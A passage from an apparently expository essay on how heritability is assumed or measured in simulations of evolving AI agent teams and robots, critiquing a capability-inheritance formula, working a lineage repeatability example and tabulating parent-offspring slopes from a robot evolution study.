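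They propose instead choosing the method that maximises *reproductive information*, a measure of how well adapted the groups are. For one type, it is roughly log₂(Ω/Q), where Ω is the number of possible types and Q is the number at least as fit as that type. If a team's type is the eighth fittest of 1,024, its reproductive information is about log₂(128) = 7 bits. The approximation can be off by up to four bits, which is negligible for organisms with thousands of bits but would be a large error for teams sorted into a thousand types.

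Choosing parents by resemblance can make a trait look heritable when it isn't. Suppose that 50 earlier teams and 50 later ones vary equally in how often they review, but are unrelated. If an experimenter pairs them in rank order, from highest to lowest, the slope will be close to 1. Peck and Waxman propose a general method for assigning parents rather than choosing them pair by pair, but a flexible method could still produce some of this effect.

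To avoid inflating the estimate, the experimenter can assign parents using only dates and shared text, and then estimate heritability from behaviour in new runs. Random mistakes in assignment lower the estimate. If a fifth of the links point to an unrelated team, a parent-offspring slope of 0.40 falls to 0.32. The experimenter should test the method on families whose parents are known before using it on others.

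### Heritability set by hand

Many simulations of evolving agents assume a value for inheritance instead of measuring one. Mao and Tino (2026), in *From Cooperation to Hierarchy*, simulate a population in which agents cooperate, compete and reproduce, to find out when some of them become lasting leaders. Each child inherits a capability C from two parents:

C = h × max(C₁, C₂) + (1 − h) × (C₁ + C₂)/2

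Mao and Tino call h the heritability coefficient and set it to 0.9 to represent strong inheritance from the fitter parent. Random mutations can then raise or lower C.

Despite its name, h is not a parent-offspring slope. Parents with capabilities of 120 and 80 have a child with 0.9 × 120 + 0.1 × 100 = 118, before mutation. Two parents at 100 have a child at 100, although the average of the parents is the same. The larger of two numbers is their average plus half the gap between them, so the formula reduces to

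C = (C₁ + C₂)/2 + h × |C₁ − C₂|/2

The parents' average counts in full for every value of h, including zero, so the slope on that average is always 1 if the gap between parents is unrelated to it. The parameter h controls an upward transmission bias. With random pairing and normally distributed capabilities, an h of 0.9 makes first-generation children better than their parents by about half a standard deviation on average, without any selection.

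Mao and Tino report that lasting hierarchies appear reliably only when mutations are large enough. But larger mutations widen the gaps between parents, and in this formula wider gaps also strengthen the upward bias. A run with h set to zero would help show how much of the result depends on that bias.

Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, also assume inheritance in a mathematical model of how fast AI systems could evolve. In its simplest version, every member of a lineage inherits the same probability of choosing one action over another. Natural selection then changes the sizes of the lineages. Other versions let agents pass on what they have learned, or generate and test several variants of themselves. Lo and Zhao prove that these additions speed up adaptation when learning is effective enough.

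The assumption suits a theory about the speed of different mechanisms, but it is little help in predicting what an observer would measure. Suppose there are two lineages of equal size, one choosing the action 30 per cent of the time and the other 70 per cent. The variance between lineages is 0.04, and the total variance of a single choice is 0.25. The repeatability of one choice is therefore only 0.16, even though each lineage passes on its probability perfectly.

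Researchers can measure heritability in simulated populations instead of assuming a value. In *Heritability in Morphological Robot Evolution*, De Carlo, Ferrante and colleagues (2021) regressed simulated robots' traits on the average of their two parents' traits. They encoded the robots in two ways, as a tree that lists the body's parts directly and as an L-system, which is a set of rewriting rules from which the body grows.

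| Trait | Slope with a tree | Slope with an L-system |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | 0.74 | 0.35 |
| Balance | 0.77 | 0.37 |
| Proportions of the body | 0.65 | 0.41 |
| Size | 0.73 | 0.47 |
| Number of limbs | 0.83 | 0.67 |

All the robots moved on the same flat ground, so differences in surroundings can't explain why the slopes are below 1. De Carlo and colleagues attribute the rest of the variation to mutation and to interactions between genes. The two encodings also wired the robots' controllers differently, which may account for part of the gap between the columns.

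No single value of h could describe all these robots, and agent teams may vary as much. A protocol written as code might pass on a habit as directly as the tree does, while a loosely worded prompt might behave more like the L-system. Until the slopes have been measured, anyone who simulates the evolution of agent teams should at least try several values of h for each trait.
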